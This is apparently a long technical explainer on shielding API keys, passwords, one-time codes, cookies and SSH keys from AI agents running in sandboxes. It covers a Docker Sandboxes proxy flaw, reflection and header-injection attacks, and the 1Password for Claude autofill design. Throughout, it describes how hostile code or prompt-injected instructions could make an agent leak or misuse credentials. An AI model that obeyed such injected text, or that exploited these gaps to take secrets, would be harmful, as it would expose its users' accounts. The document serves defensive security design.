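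Kennedy confirmed the flaw with a dummy Anthropic key and a local test server. Thirteen built-in integrations share the faulty code, including those for OpenAI, GitHub and Google, but Kennedy tested only Anthropic's. The flaw affects every version from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0 on macOS, Windows and Linux. Nobody has established whether Docker's cloud sandboxes, which keep secrets in a separate store, ever had the same flaw. There were no reports of attacks when Kennedy published.

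Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November. According to the technology magazine PCQuest, the new version enforces the approved destinations for both API keys and OAuth credentials. Docker keeps a separate list for each, so approving a host for one does not approve it for the other. An approval that lists no hosts counts as no approval, and a kit that requests additional hosts triggers a new prompt.

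The destination check failed because the proxy let the kit determine the result, even though the check was meant to constrain the kit. The key never entered the sandbox, so an operator who looked only at where it was stored would have found nothing wrong. A sound check compares each request with the list the user approved, just before the proxy uses the secret.

Two other design choices increased the possible damage. Docker makes stored secrets available to every sandbox on the machine by default, so the key at risk was usually the one that all the user's agents shared. The Hacker News reports that the log recorded that the proxy had allowed a connection, but not that it had added a key. A user who ran third-party kits on an affected version cannot use that log to rule out a theft, so PCQuest's advice to replace any key that may have leaked is sound. Tracekit Box logs each use of a secret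 with the name of the receiving host, which those users would have needed to check for a theft.

Kennedy scores the flaw's severity at 6.9 and Docker at 5.6 on CVSS 4.0, the standard ten-point scale. They disagree about whether to count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. Leaving this harm out seems hard to justify, since the product's purpose is to protect that key.

### Credentials that the sandbox supplies

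A request may already contain an attacker's credential when it reaches the proxy. If the service accepts that credential, it carries out the request in the attacker's account. An agent trying to upload a confidential file to the company's storage could then send it to the attacker's storage instead, even though the company's own secret remains safe.

Overwriting the header prevents this only if the service reads credentials from a single header, and many services accept several. *Docker Sandboxes*, a page on the vulnerability tracker stack.watch, lists one such flaw, CVE-2026-105452, from October 2026. Docker's proxy inserted the real credential but removed other authentication headers only when they held one of its own dummy values. Any other credential in those headers reached the service with the real one, and with some services it could determine which account the request used.

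The proxy should remove every authentication header that the service accepts from the sandbox's request, whatever the header contains, before it adds its own. CapSeal's broker instead rejects any request that carries such a header. Cloudflare's example function copies all the sandbox's headers and sets one of them, so a developer who adapts it for a service that reads several authentication headers has to delete the others.

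Placeholder replacement cannot rely on overwriting the header, because the sandbox is supposed to write it, so hostile code can put the attacker's token where the placeholder belongs. Tracekit Box would apparently forward that token, since Ghosh designed it to control which hosts an agent may reach, not what the agent sends them. A stricter proxy could refuse any value in that header except the placeholder.

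### Secrets that come back in the response

Reflection happens when the receiving server repeats a secret in its response, which returns the secret to a sandbox that was not meant to have it. For example, if an error message quotes the headers of a failed request, the sandbox receives the real token even though the proxy sent it only to an approved host.

Proxies search responses for secrets that the server has repeated. When Docker's proxy has filled in a custom secret, it checks the response's headers and body for the plain value and three common encodings of it, and masks any match. It does not do this for Docker's built-in services, so a GitHub token stored in the usual way stays hidden only if GitHub does not repeat it.

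Such a search is hard to make complete. A compressed response hides the secret, so Tracekit Box asks servers for uncompressed ones. A server may also split the secret across partial responses, so both proxies refuse these when they have a secret to look for. Docker's proxy does not inspect WebSocket connections, which stay open for messages in both directions, while Tracekit Box refuses to open them to hosts that receive a secret. Docker warns that its search can also miss a secret that the service has split across separate fields.

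Three of the nine faults Ghosh found by fuzzing were in this part of the program. It passed on responses with certain invalid status codes without searching them for secrets. The marker that replaced a secret could combine with the text around it to form the secret again. When one secret contained another, parts of the longer one could remain in a response that arrived in pieces. Ghosh fixed all three faults, but no fix can cover every way a server might transform a secret. For example, any search for known forms would miss a token returned backwards.

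Masking is therefore a second line of defence, after the choice of destination. An operator should never allow a real key to go to a service that echoes requests for testing. If an otherwise suitable host has a diagnostic page that repeats headers, the operator can restrict the secret to the paths the task requires, as CapSeal's capabilities do.

A response can also contain a secret that was never in the sandbox, such as the new token at the end of an OAuth login. Docker's proxy masks these responses too, but until October 2026 it could miss some of them. According to the record for CVE-2026-105570 at stack.watch, the masking code matched host names case-sensitively, while the routing code ignored case. A request with unusual capitals in the host name therefore reached the real login service, but the proxy did not recognise the response as one to mask. If the user completed the login, the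 sandbox received the unmasked tokens.

### Services that expect the key in the URL

Some services, including the Federal Reserve data service that rejected a request from Corvic AI's vault, read the key from a URL parameter. A proxy that writes only headers cannot supply that parameter, which rules out Tracekit Box and Docker's custom secrets for these services. Cloudflare's functions receive the whole request, so a developer can have one add the key on the host just before forwarding the request.

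Keys in URLs need more care than keys in headers, because servers and proxies routinely log URLs. One of Cloudflare's examples logs the URL of each request it refuses, which is harmless because that function handles no secret. If a function had already added the key to the URL, the same line would log the key too. Such a function should write its log entry before adding the key.

The response may also contain the URL. A service that returns results in pages often includes a link to the next page, and that link may contain the key. A redirect address may contain it too. The proxy has to remove the key from both, and add it again if the sandbox follows the link or redirect to a host that is allowed to receive it. If a service accepts the key in either the URL or a header, the operator should use the header.

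## Browser login forms and the password that reaches the page

A proxy on the trusted host can add the GitHub token to a finished request. It cannot add the supplier password the same way, because the supplier's page builds the login request itself and puts the password in the body with the other fields it has prepared.

Some of those fields tie the request to one visit. Many sites put a random value in the form and reject any login that arrives without it, which stops other websites from submitting the form without the user's knowledge. The site's reply to the login carries the session cookie, which the agent needs in the browser where it will look up the price. A program on the host could fetch the login page, submit the form and copy the cookie into the browser, but someone would have to write that program for each site and fix it whenever the site changed.

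The page's scripts may also read or change the password before it is sent. Stock and Johns (2014), in *Protecting Users Against XSS-based Password Manager Abuse*, examined login forms on 2,143 popular websites and found scripts that read the password on 325 of them. Most of these scripts only checked the input, such as the password's length, but a few changed the password before sending it.

Password managers avoid these difficulties by autofilling the password into the form as if the user had typed it. The page then completes the login.

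### From the password manager to the server

*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* divides autofill into seven steps. When an agent logs in, the model opens the page instead of the user, and either the model or the password manager submits the form.

| Step | Password in the page? | Password elsewhere in the browser? | Password on the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user opens a page with a login form | No | Password manager only | No |
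| 2. The manager detects the form and offers the logins saved for that site | No | Password manager only | No |
| 3. The user picks one | No | Password manager only | No |
| 4. The manager writes the password into the form | Yes | Password manager | No |
| 5. The user submits the form | Yes | Password manager | No |
| 6. The browser creates a request to the server | Yes | Password manager and the request | No |
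| 7. The browser sends the request | Yes, until the page closes or something clears the field | Password manager and the request | Yes, encrypted if the site uses HTTPS |

The password is exposed from step 4, when every script on the page can read the field. On submission, the browser gathers the form's fields into a list of names and values, encodes the list, and addresses the request to the URL the form specifies. A script can change that URL or the field names until the form is submitted. HTTPS protects the password only at step 7, after scripts on the page have had access to it.

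### The model, the browser and the page's scripts

The model receives only what the harness passes to it, usually screenshots or the page's text and structure. A screenshot shows dots in place of the password, but a tool that reads the form's fields can return the real value. If the password manager fills and submits the form while the harness is not capturing the page, the password stays out of the context and the logs.

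The browser has to handle the password to send it, so anyone who logs in must trust the browser. Extensions don't need the password, but some have permissions that let them read it. Five researchers collected 101,414 extensions from Chrome's store in 2022 and checked the permissions each one requested. They found 12,576 that could run scripts on any page and 4,169 that could read the body of any request. Nineteen of the extensions that could read request bodies had at least half a million users. Few of these extensions are likely to be malicious, but an attacker who takes over an honest one inherits its permissions.

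The page's scripts can also come from an attacker. In 2024 an attack on one popular JavaScript library put malicious code into more than 100,000 websites. Attackers also use cross-site scripting (XSS), which makes a site serve their code as part of its own page. The browser cannot distinguish that code from the site's, so it lets the code read the login form.

Automatic filling made XSS worse. Stock and Johns tested six browsers and found that five filled in a saved password without any action by the user, even on a different page of the same site. Code injected anywhere on the site could therefore add a login form, wait for the browser to fill it, and send the password away. Stock and Johns counted 1,850 of the 2,143 sites as open to this attack if they had an XSS flaw. The sixth browser, Internet Explorer, filled the form only after the user chose a login from a menu that page scripts could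 not reach. Most products that fill passwords for agents need a similar check, because an agent can open pages and click on things in much the way an XSS attacker would want a user to.

### How 1Password fills a form for Claude

The password manager company 1Password has built such a check into 1Password for Claude, which logs Anthropic's agent in to websites in the user's own browser. It currently runs only on Macs. It fills in usernames, passwords and one-time codes, but not passkeys, and 1Password warns that sites with a "Sign in with Google" button may not work.

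Suppose the employee uses it for the supplier's site. The Claude desktop app must first complete a one-time pairing with the 1Password desktop app. 1Password uses the operating system's code-signing checks to confirm that the requesting program is a validly signed Anthropic app and is on a list of approved partners. The employee then confirms the pairing for one 1Password account.

When the agent starts a session, Claude's app gives the session an identifier, and 1Password issues cryptographic keys for it. Every later request must include proof that the sender holds those keys, so another browser extension can't pose as the agent, and one session can't use a login that the employee approved for a different session.

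When the agent reaches the login page, it asks 1Password for access and may add a short reason. An attacker may have influenced that reason through text on a web page, so 1Password treats the whole request as an unverified claim. It uses the request to find matching logins and shows the request to the employee as plain text. The employee can approve the suggested login, choose another or refuse. The agent receives nothing before approval, and afterwards it learns only the saved login's title, username and associated websites.

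The desktop app then sends the approved login to 1Password's browser extension over an encrypted channel on the same machine. The extension keeps it encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk. It destroys its copy when the agent reports that the task is finished, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. The nine-hour limit applies to the extension's copy, and the page should have the password for only a moment.

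Before filling in a login, the extension checks that the page matches a website saved with that login. So if an injected instruction sends the agent to a copy of the supplier's site at another address, and the employee approves the request out of habit, the extension still won't fill in the form.

The agent then pauses and stops reading the page until 1Password has filled in the form, submitted it and checked whether the submission went through. If the submission fails, 1Password clears every field it filled before the agent resumes. Otherwise the agent might return to a page with an error message and the password still in the form.

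1Password also removes its own buttons and suggestions from any tab the agent controls. Otherwise, an agent could click an ordinary autofill suggestion and get a login that nobody had approved for it.

The pause protects the password from the model, but this seems to depend on Claude's software not reading the form while paused, since Claude's browser extension operates web pages and could read a form field. The page's scripts keep running during the pause, so a hostile script could copy the password and later write it into the page's visible text, where the model would read it. Clearing the form after a failed submission does not remove such a copy.

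1Password lists four risks that it accepts. The first is an attacker who can already run code on the Mac, either with administrator rights or under the user's account. This risk grows if the agent also runs commands under that account, since an injected instruction could then make it run the attacker's code. The second is that 1Password relies on Claude's app, once paired, to describe its sessions accurately, although a compromised app would still need the user's approval for each login it requested. The third is that the website and any script on the page can read a password once it is submitted. The fourth is that 1Password does not control what the agent does after it logs in.

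The third of these can't be engineered away by a password manager that fills ordinary forms.

### H Company's browsers and the question of whose host to trust

H Company, which offers browser agents through an API, lets customers link a 1Password vault to a browser that it hosts. When the vault contains a login for the page the agent has open, the agent gets an extra action that types the secret into the form. The secret never passes through the customer's API requests. Agents can also use a browser on the customer's own device, but H Company rejects attempts to link a vault to that browser because it wants secrets to stay inside its own infrastructure.

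1Password for Claude keeps the password on the user's Mac and away from Anthropic's servers, while H Company stores it on its own servers instead of the user's device.

*Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) describes a 1Password product that has a person approve each login on their own device. 1Password then sends the password through an encrypted channel to its extension in a remote browser run by the company Browserbase. Nobody along the way can read the password, but the channel ends on Browserbase's machine, and the page there receives the password as it would in any other browser.

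The placement rule can't settle which of these is right, because someone first has to rank the machines by how much they trust them. H Company can vouch for its own servers but not for a customer's laptop, where other software may be able to read the browser's memory. An employee who already types the supplier password into that laptop every morning gains little from H Company's restriction and has to trust one more company. But if the manufacturer has a shared account with the supplier and doesn't want individual employees to know its password, a hosted browser is a better place for it than the laptop. The account's owner should decide, since the owner bears the loss if the password leaks.

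To link a 1Password vault, a customer gives H Company a service account token that can open the whole vault whenever an agent needs something from it. With the Browserbase product, by contrast, a person releases each login. H Company's customers should create a separate vault containing only the logins their agents use.

The two companies also match pages to logins differently. H Company allows a login saved for a domain to be used on any of its subdomains. An agent at test.hcompany.ai may therefore use a login saved for hcompany.ai, but not one saved for prod.hcompany.ai. If several logins fit, the closest match is used. Allowing subdomains has the same weakness as wildcards in a proxy's list of hosts, because whoever controls a subdomain can receive the password for the main site. Saving each login under the exact hostname of its login page avoids most of the problem.

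### A random value in place of the password

All these products put the real password in the page. In 2014, Stock and Johns proposed keeping it out. Their password manager fills the form with a random value, called a nonce, and swaps in the password only in the outgoing request, after the page has finished with it. A script that reads the form gets only the nonce, which can't be used to log in to the supplier's site.

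This is placeholder replacement applied to a form, and it is also vulnerable to reflection. Stock and Johns describe an attack in which injected code copies the nonce into a new field called "query" and redirects the form to the site's search page. If the manager replaced the nonce wherever it appeared, the site would receive the real password as a search term and print it on the results page, where the injected code could read it.

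Their manager therefore replaces the nonce with the password only if the request is going to the password's site and the nonce is in a field with the same name as the original password field. It also ignores GET requests, which carry form fields in the URL. Otherwise, a script could switch the form from POST to GET and read the password from the next page's address.

Stock and Johns built a working version of the method as a Firefox extension and estimated from their survey that it would fail on 30 of the 2,143 sites, or about 1.4%. Twenty-three of these hashed the password before sending it, meaning that a script ran it through a one-way function and sent the result. One more encoded it, and six sent it in a GET request.

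Firefox later removed the function that such an extension needs, and no other major browser had offered it. Today an extension can inspect a request at several stages before it leaves, and at some of them it can cancel the request or change its headers. But the browser gives it a read-only copy of the body, where the password is. For more than a decade, developers have asked for extensions to be able to change the body. The browser makers have not allowed it, and *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* reports finding no explanation.

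### The W3C's attempt to hide passwords from scripts

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, considered a similar idea in the same year. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation suggested that a site could mark a password field so that the browser would fill it with a placeholder. Hoffman-Andrews thought this would work for ordinary forms, even if a script triggered the submission, but not for sites whose scripts take the password out of the form and send it in a separate request.

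Smith (2014), in *Re*, a reply on the W3C's mailing list, argued that the placeholder scheme could work for those sites too. If the placeholder were a long random string, the browser could recognise it in any request, however the page had rearranged the form. Smith also saw a benefit that Stock and Johns had not discussed. Some browsers run each page in a restricted process and leave network traffic to a more privileged one. If only the privileged process had the password, an attacker who broke into the page's process would not get it. Smith conceded that the attacker might be able to use the password without reading it, and that the scheme would conflict with pages that encrypt passwords before sending them.

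Replacing the placeholder in any request would also make the attack through the search page possible again. Smith suggested limiting the domains that could receive a password, but this doesn't help if the search page and login page share a domain. Checking the field's name does help, but it allows less flexibility than Smith wanted.

W3C's *Credential Management Level 1*, a 2016 draft standard, described the credential object that Chrome once gave to pages, which contained a password the page couldn't read. The browser would add the password to the request body just before sending the request.

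The protection was incomplete because the script could send the object to any address under the site's registered domain. It could also choose the name of the password field, since sites use different names. Hostile code could name the field "query" and send the object to a search page. The draft acknowledged that an XSS attack could leak the password through a vulnerable address on the same site, and advised developers to restrict which scripts their pages could run.

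In 2017, Chrome's developers gave up on hiding passwords from web pages. In February 2018, Apple's Wilander asked the W3C to reconsider, recalling that both Apple and Mozilla had raised concerns. By then, researchers had found web trackers taking credentials from browsers' password managers, and an analytics company had collected passwords by accident.

The request failed. In W3C's *Credential Management Level 1* (draft of 22 November 2026), the password is a property that any script on the page can read once the page has received the login, and the sample code copies it into a form. The draft still advises developers to restrict where a page can send data, so that an XSS attack does not lead to lasting access to the account. It also suggests that future types of credential might be sent only to addresses on the same site, a restriction the 2016 draft had tried to apply to passwords.

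### The swap inside Firefox

*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* revisits Stock and Johns's idea with a modified browser. It adds a stage to Firefox's request processing and adapts Bitwarden, an open-source password manager, to use it.

1. Bitwarden writes a nonce into the password field and remembers the page, the field's name and the saved login.
2. The page submits the form, and its scripts and the browser's other extensions see only the nonce.
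3. Bitwarden inspects the request and decides whether the replacement would be safe.
4. After the last point at which any extension can read the body, Firefox asks Bitwarden for the real password and the site it belongs to.
5. Firefox checks the details again, rebuilds the body with the password in it, and sends the request.

The timing in step 4 addresses malicious extensions, which the 2014 proposal did not consider. If the browser swapped in the password any earlier, an extension with permission to read requests could take it from the request body.

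In step 3, the password manager must check that the login page is not inside a frame on another page, that the connection is secure, that the destination is the site saved with the login, and that the nonce is not in the URL. It must also check that the nonce is in a field with the same name as the one Bitwarden filled. Firefox then checks the destination and field name again, and confirms that the field contains only the nonce. If a check fails, the request goes out with the nonce still in it, so the login fails but the password is safe.

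These checks stop most reflection attacks but not all. A site may have a page that repeats every field it receives, whatever the field's name, and a script could direct the form there. The researchers therefore recommend that password managers remember the exact address that received the password at the first login and send the password only there. They found this attack while trying to break their own design. They also tried injecting scripts into a test page and using extensions that could read every request, but these attempts did not obtain the password.

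The researchers then tested whether the swap would break real websites. They started from a list of the thousand most popular sites in May 2022 and found 573 distinct login pages. A script submitted a username and password on each, once in ordinary Firefox and once in the modified version, while a proxy recorded what the browsers sent. The requests were identical on 554 pages, or 97%.

On 11 of the remaining pages, a script that normally hashes the password hashes the nonce instead, so the server rejects the login. On the other eight, a script alters the nonce, for example by encoding it, so the browser can't find it to replace it.

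| Study | Login pages | Pages where the swap would fail | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and Johns, 2014 | 2,143 | 30 (1.4%) | 23 hash the password, 1 encodes it, 6 use GET |
| *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*, 2025 | 573 | 19 (3.3%) | 11 hash the password, 8 alter it |

The second study is better evidence because it compared the requests, whereas Stock and Johns inferred the failures from reading scripts. However, an identical request is a good sign that a login would succeed but doesn't prove it. The popular sites it tested may also differ from a small industrial supplier's site, and some will have changed since 2022.

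The swap took about 0.44 seconds of an average 4.5-second request, because Firefox has to take the request body apart and rebuild it. This delay hardly matters for logins that happen a few times a day.

The response to a failed login matters more. The researchers expect people to type the password by hand on incompatible sites, which exposes it to the page, so an attacker's script could break the login on purpose to capture the password. An agent's password manager would have the same weakness if it fell back on ordinary autofill after a failure. It is safer to keep a fixed list of incompatible sites, which the researchers recommend for password managers in general, and to stop and ask the user when a login fails on any other site.

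They also applied the method to FIDO2, a login standard in which the user's device signs a challenge from the site with a private key. A hostile script can't copy the key, but it can tamper with the messages that pass through the page and register the attacker's device in place of the user's. To prevent this, the site sends the real messages in a header that the modified Firefox removes before any script or extension can see it, and the page works with dummy values. The attacks that had succeeded in ordinary Firefox failed in the modified version. Unlike the password swap, this protection requires every site to change its server code, though only by two or three lines.

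Several people who work on browsers told the researchers they were open to adopting the password swap but didn't know when anyone would have time for it. One recalled that an earlier attempt to protect credentials from page scripts had run into difficulty because websites had to adopt it and because it had no defence against reflection. The new design needs no change on most sites and defends against reflection, so the remaining obstacle seems to be the browser makers' priorities.

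### Whether the page needs the password

Of the 573 tested login pages, 19 are consumers by design because their scripts compute something from the password. The other 554 only have to get the password into a request, and the modified Firefox shows that the browser can do this instead. They are consumers only because the browsers people use don't support the swap. An operator who applies the placement rule with one of those browsers may release the supplier password to the page, but should reconsider if browser makers adopt the change.

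Most people use whatever browser they are given, but a company that runs agents in a sandbox can choose its own. It could use the researchers' published code without waiting for browser makers to adopt the change. It would then have to maintain a modified Firefox, applying every Firefox security update to its own copy.

A credential proxy that already decrypts the sandbox's traffic could in principle make the same swap without any change to the browser. It would handle the login request after the page had finished with it, as the modified Firefox does. It would need the same checks on the exact address, method and field name, and it would also have to search the response for the password. Cloudflare's functions could do all this, but a developer would have to write the checks. If a site hashes the password in the page, neither the modified browser nor the proxy would help, and the operator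 would have to release the password or do without the login.

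## Signing keys, one-time codes, session cookies and other mixed cases

A placeholder fails on a site that hashes the password in the page, because the server expects the hash rather than the password. Many programs outside the browser also send a value computed from a secret instead of the secret itself. For example, Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, gives its customers an access key made up of an ID and a secret. The customer's program includes the ID in every request and signs the request with the secret, which it never sends. AWS repeats the calculation to check the signature.

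### Signing a request to AWS

Suppose the purchasing agent has to save the supplier's price in S3, Amazon's file storage service. A command in the sandbox writes a PUT request with the path /prices/4471.txt and the body "12.40". Signature Version 4, the signing method AWS documents, then works as follows.

1. Write the request in a standard form, which includes the method, the path, selected headers and a hash of the body.
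2. Hash that text.
3. Build a "string to sign", *T*, from the algorithm's name, the time, the scope (date, region and service) and the hash from step 2.
4. Derive a signing key, *K*, from the secret, *s*.
5. Compute a keyed hash of *T* with *K*, and put the result in the Authorization header.

If HMAC(*k*, *m*) is the keyed hash of a message *m* under a key *k*, the last two steps are:

*K* = HMAC(HMAC(HMAC(HMAC("AWS4" + *s*, date), region), service), "aws4_request")

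signature = HMAC(*K*, *T*)

If anyone changes the price from 12.40 to 1.24 after step 5, the body's hash changes, so *T* changes and the signature no longer matches. Each request needs its own signature, so a proxy cannot add one fixed header to every request.

Placeholder replacement fails for signing too. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes placeholders that the company's agent service puts in the sandbox's environment variables, and warns that a program that signs with one produces an invalid signature. The proxy can't fix the request by swapping in the real key, because the placeholder was used to compute the signature but does not appear in it.

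The host can perform all five steps, so the sandbox still does not need the AWS secret, and N(*s*) is {host}. According to NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing*, OpenShell's proxy removes the Authorization header that the sandboxed program made with a placeholder and signs the request again with the real keys. It must finish any other changes to the signed parts before it signs.

An operator without a signing proxy can move the whole call to the customer's application, which already has the key. *Managed Agents*, a developer reference that appears to be Anthropic's own, suggests this for authenticated command-line tools such as Amazon's. The agent asks for an operation by name, and the application makes the call and returns the result.

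A signing proxy also signs requests from hostile code, so it matters which services it signs for. NVIDIA requires operators to enable signing for each endpoint. Its list of supported services includes STS, which issues temporary AWS credentials. If hostile code sends STS a properly signed request, the response may contain a new access key and secret, which the sandbox will receive unless the proxy masks them. Anthropic's placeholders have the same limitation, because substitution works only on outgoing requests. If a program uses the stored secret to obtain a session token, the token arrives in the sandbox unmasked. Anthropic tells developers to make such exchanges themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

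### One-time codes and passkeys

The six-digit codes that many sites ask for after a password also come from a keyed hash. The site and the user's authenticator app share a secret called the seed. Under TOTP, the usual standard, both compute

code = Trunc(HMAC(seed, ⌊*t*/30⌋)) mod 10⁶

where *t* is the time in seconds since the start of 1970 and Trunc turns part of the hash into a number. The code normally changes every 30 seconds. The calculation needs only the seed and a clock, so the host can do it and should keep the seed. The code is a credential in its own right, and in an ordinary browser only the login page can submit it. The operator may therefore release it to the supplier's page, just before the page needs it.

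1Password does this for Claude, outside the model's view. A hostile script on the page can still read the password and the code and pass both to an attacker who logs in immediately, though the attacker cannot compute later codes. The standard tells servers to reject a code that has already worked once, so the agent's own login may then fail for no apparent reason.

The seed is most exposed when someone turns on two-step login, because the site displays it, usually as a QR code. If the agent does the setup, a screenshot of that page puts the seed in the model's context and the logs, so a person should do it instead. Many people then store the seed in the same vault as the password. The placement rule allows this, since both are on the host, but anyone who can open that vault has both login factors.

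A passkey leaves less to steal. It is a private key kept in an authenticator, such as a phone, hardware token or password manager. At each login, the site sends a new challenge, and the authenticator signs it together with data that identifies the site. The site checks the signature with a public key it stored earlier. Only the authenticator uses the private key, and the signature it releases works only for that login at that site. Under the rule, the key therefore stays out of the sandbox.

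The authenticator on the host can be hard to connect to the browser, which may run on another machine. Browser testing tools can avoid this problem by creating a virtual authenticator inside the automated browser, but this puts the private key in the sandbox, where hostile code may be able to copy it.

A key kept on the host can still be misused, because the authenticator relies on the browser to report which site is open. An attacker who has taken over the sandbox's browser can use it to forward a challenge they received from the real supplier, and the host will sign it. Requiring the user to approve each signature helps, as long as the user notices a request that comes at the wrong moment.

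### Session cookies and saved browser profiles

Whether the agent logs in with a password, a code or a passkey, the site usually responds with a session cookie, which is a new bearer credential. Jin and colleagues treat a replayable session token as equivalent to the secret itself and aim to keep both from the agent.

The browser adds the cookie to every request to the site, but a proxy on the host could do that instead. It would take the real cookie out of the login response, give the browser a random value, and replace that value with the real cookie in later requests. Sites can mark a cookie "HttpOnly", which hides it from the page's scripts, so they could not detect the swap. The mark does not hide the cookie from other programs in the sandbox. The swap is harder when a site keeps its session token in page storage, because the site's own scripts have to read it there.

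Anthropic's placeholders cannot make this swap because they leave responses unchanged. A developer could write a Cloudflare function to do it, but it would have to handle every cookie the site sets or renews. Without such a proxy, only the browser uses the cookie, so the rule allows the sandbox to hold it.

The cookie should last no longer than the task. 1Password's extension destroys its copy of the supplier password when the agent finishes, but this does not end the session on the supplier's site. The agent or the harness has to log out, and the site then has to cancel the session on its server. Closing the browser without logging out may leave a copied cookie working for weeks.

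Many operators save the browser profile, the folder where a browser keeps its cookies and other site data, so that the agent doesn't have to log in each time. Done carefully, this can be safer than releasing the password. If an employee logs in on a trusted computer and copies only the cookie for the supplier's site into the sandbox, the page there never receives the password. Releasing the password is justified only when the agent has to log in by itself. However, the employee has to log in again whenever the session expires, and some sites reject a cookie that arrives from an unfamiliar network.

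Copying the employee's everyday profile would be much worse, because it probably contains sessions for email and other accounts that the task doesn't use, and N(*s*) is empty for those cookies. An operator should create a separate profile for each account the agent uses and store it on the host between tasks as carefully as a password. Starting each task from the original copy is also better than saving the profile after each task, because hostile code may have changed the used profile, for instance by adding an extension.

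Device Bound Session Credentials, a scheme that Chrome's developers proposed, makes stolen cookies less useful. At login the browser creates a key pair, keeps the private key in the computer's security chip, and gives the site the public key. The site then issues short-lived cookies, and the browser has to sign a challenge with the private key to renew them. A thief who copies only the cookie loses access when it expires.

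Binding a session to a device also stops a saved profile from working for long on another machine, because the private key stays behind. An operator who wants device-bound sessions in a sandbox must therefore decide where to keep that key. Signing a challenge does not require the browser, so under the rule, the key belongs on the host and only the short-lived cookies enter the sandbox. However, existing browsers are designed to use a key on their own machine, so the operator would have to build the connection to the host. Hostile code in the sandbox could still use the session while the sandbox was running.

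### The token in the Git remote

A coding agent needs a repository token for as long as it fetches and uploads changes, so where the token is kept matters more than it would for a single login. The crudest way to authenticate is to write the token into the address Git stores for the server's copy of the repository. Git then saves the token in .git/config, a text file that any program in the sandbox can normally read. Sufy, which provides sandboxes for agents, removes the token from this file after copying the repository, unless the developer turns on an option called "dangerouslyStoreCredentials".

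*Managed Agents* states that the Git remote in Anthropic's agent service leads to a proxy and does not contain the token. The account by Anthropic's engineers did not specify which was the case. The proxy, on Anthropic's side, adds the token to fetches, uploads and GitHub API calls after they leave the container. The token never enters the container, so code there, including code that the agent writes, cannot read it.

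That text appears in a third party's copy of a software package, so it is weaker evidence than a page on Anthropic's own site. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* describes what the token is for but not where the service keeps it. It also explains that a developer can replace the token while a session is running. This is simple if a proxy supplies the token and awkward if the token is in a file inside the sandbox.

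Anthropic documents a similar design for cloud sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. The Git program in the virtual machine has a limited credential, which a proxy verifies and exchanges for the real GitHub token. Together, the two designs make it very likely that code in a Managed Agents sandbox cannot read the repository token, as the placement rule requires.

Hostile code can still use the connection. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the proxy blocks branch deletions, tag uploads, and API requests for repositories the user has not attached to the session. But it does not limit which branches an upload can change, so hostile code could alter the main branch. Anthropic recommends preventing this with GitHub's branch protection rules. In Managed Agents, if an agent only needs to read code, the developer can supply a token that allows copying the repository but not uploading to it.

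The arrangement also depends on who runs the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, customers can run the agent's commands on their own machines, but the service then rejects any session with an attached repository. These customers have to authenticate Git another way, and could easily end up storing the token in .git/config.

### SSH without a key or a socket

Managed Agents accepts only HTTPS addresses for repositories and rejects SSH ones. This fits the proxy design, because an HTTPS request has a header where the proxy can put a token. SSH has no such header, and an SSH client proves who it is by signing data from the current connection with a private key.

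The host can produce that signature, so under the rule, the private key stays out of the sandbox. The usual method is agent forwarding, in which programs in the sandbox send signing requests through a socket (a channel between programs) to a program on the host that holds the key. Docker Sandboxes works this way. Programs in the sandbox can't copy the key, but any of them may be able to use the socket to log in to every server that accepts the key.

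Jin and colleagues considered this too much authority and too hard to restrict, so CapSeal's broker makes the SSH connection itself, and neither the private key nor a forwarding socket enters the sandbox. A capability for SSH specifies the server, the user account, how the command must begin, and the maximum number of arguments and bytes of output. In one test request, the limits were three arguments and 2,048 bytes. The broker compares the server's identity key with the one recorded in the capability, so a different machine using the same name cannot receive the command. It then runs the command and returns the output.

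Forwarding and CapSeal both satisfy the placement rule, but CapSeal leaves hostile code with fewer ways to misuse the key. How much it helps depends on the permitted commands. If an approved program can start other programs, an attacker may be able to choose arguments that make it run something else. CapSeal suits an agent that has to read a log or restart a service, but it works less well for Git, which needs access to the repository's files in the sandbox throughout the connection.

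CapSeal did not leak an SSH key in the experiments, but neither did the comparison systems, so the results do not show that its SSH design prevents theft. The argument for the design therefore rests on how it is built.

### A payment key for a program under test

So far the agent has used each credential through an existing tool, but an agent that writes software may also have to run a new program that needs a secret. Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation* describes a demonstration in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds an online bookshop that takes payments through Stripe. The shop's code contains a placeholder for the Stripe key, and the real key goes into 1Password without passing through Codex's context.

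*1Password is now a trusted access layer for OpenAI's Codex* (Kromhout van der Meer and Menke, 2026) explains that Codex communicates with 1Password through a local server that uses MCP, a common protocol for giving agents tools. Codex can create a set of variables for the project and list their names, but the server never returns their values. The shop reads the values from a ".env" file, the usual place for such settings.

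This file is a named pipe, which looks like a file but passes data directly from 1Password to the program that reads it, so the values are never on the disk. The first attempt to read them prompts the user for approval. According to 1Password's documentation, every process can then read the file until 1Password locks or the user disables the file.

1Password suggests testing the file by printing it with the command "cat". The MCP server withholds the values from Codex, but once the user has approved access for the shop, Codex could print the file too and receive the Stripe key as a tool result, unless its own sandbox blocks the file. 1Password's June 2026 claim that the values exist in memory only for the authorized process is therefore too strong.

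The key can also reach the model while being added to the vault. The MCP server lets an agent add secrets, and a user who pastes a key into the chat for the agent to store puts it in the model's context. 1Password advises replacing any key that was in the code in plain text, since copies may remain in the Git history or the agent's memory.

Whether the shop needs the Stripe key depends on how it uses the key. When the shop charges a customer, it sends the key to Stripe in the Authorization header, which a credential proxy can fill in. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* shows how to combine such a proxy with 1Password. The user gives Docker a reference to a 1Password item, Docker reads the value on the host when the proxy needs it, and the sandbox gets only a placeholder. For the outgoing payment request, this setup follows the placement rule, unlike keeping the key in the .env file.

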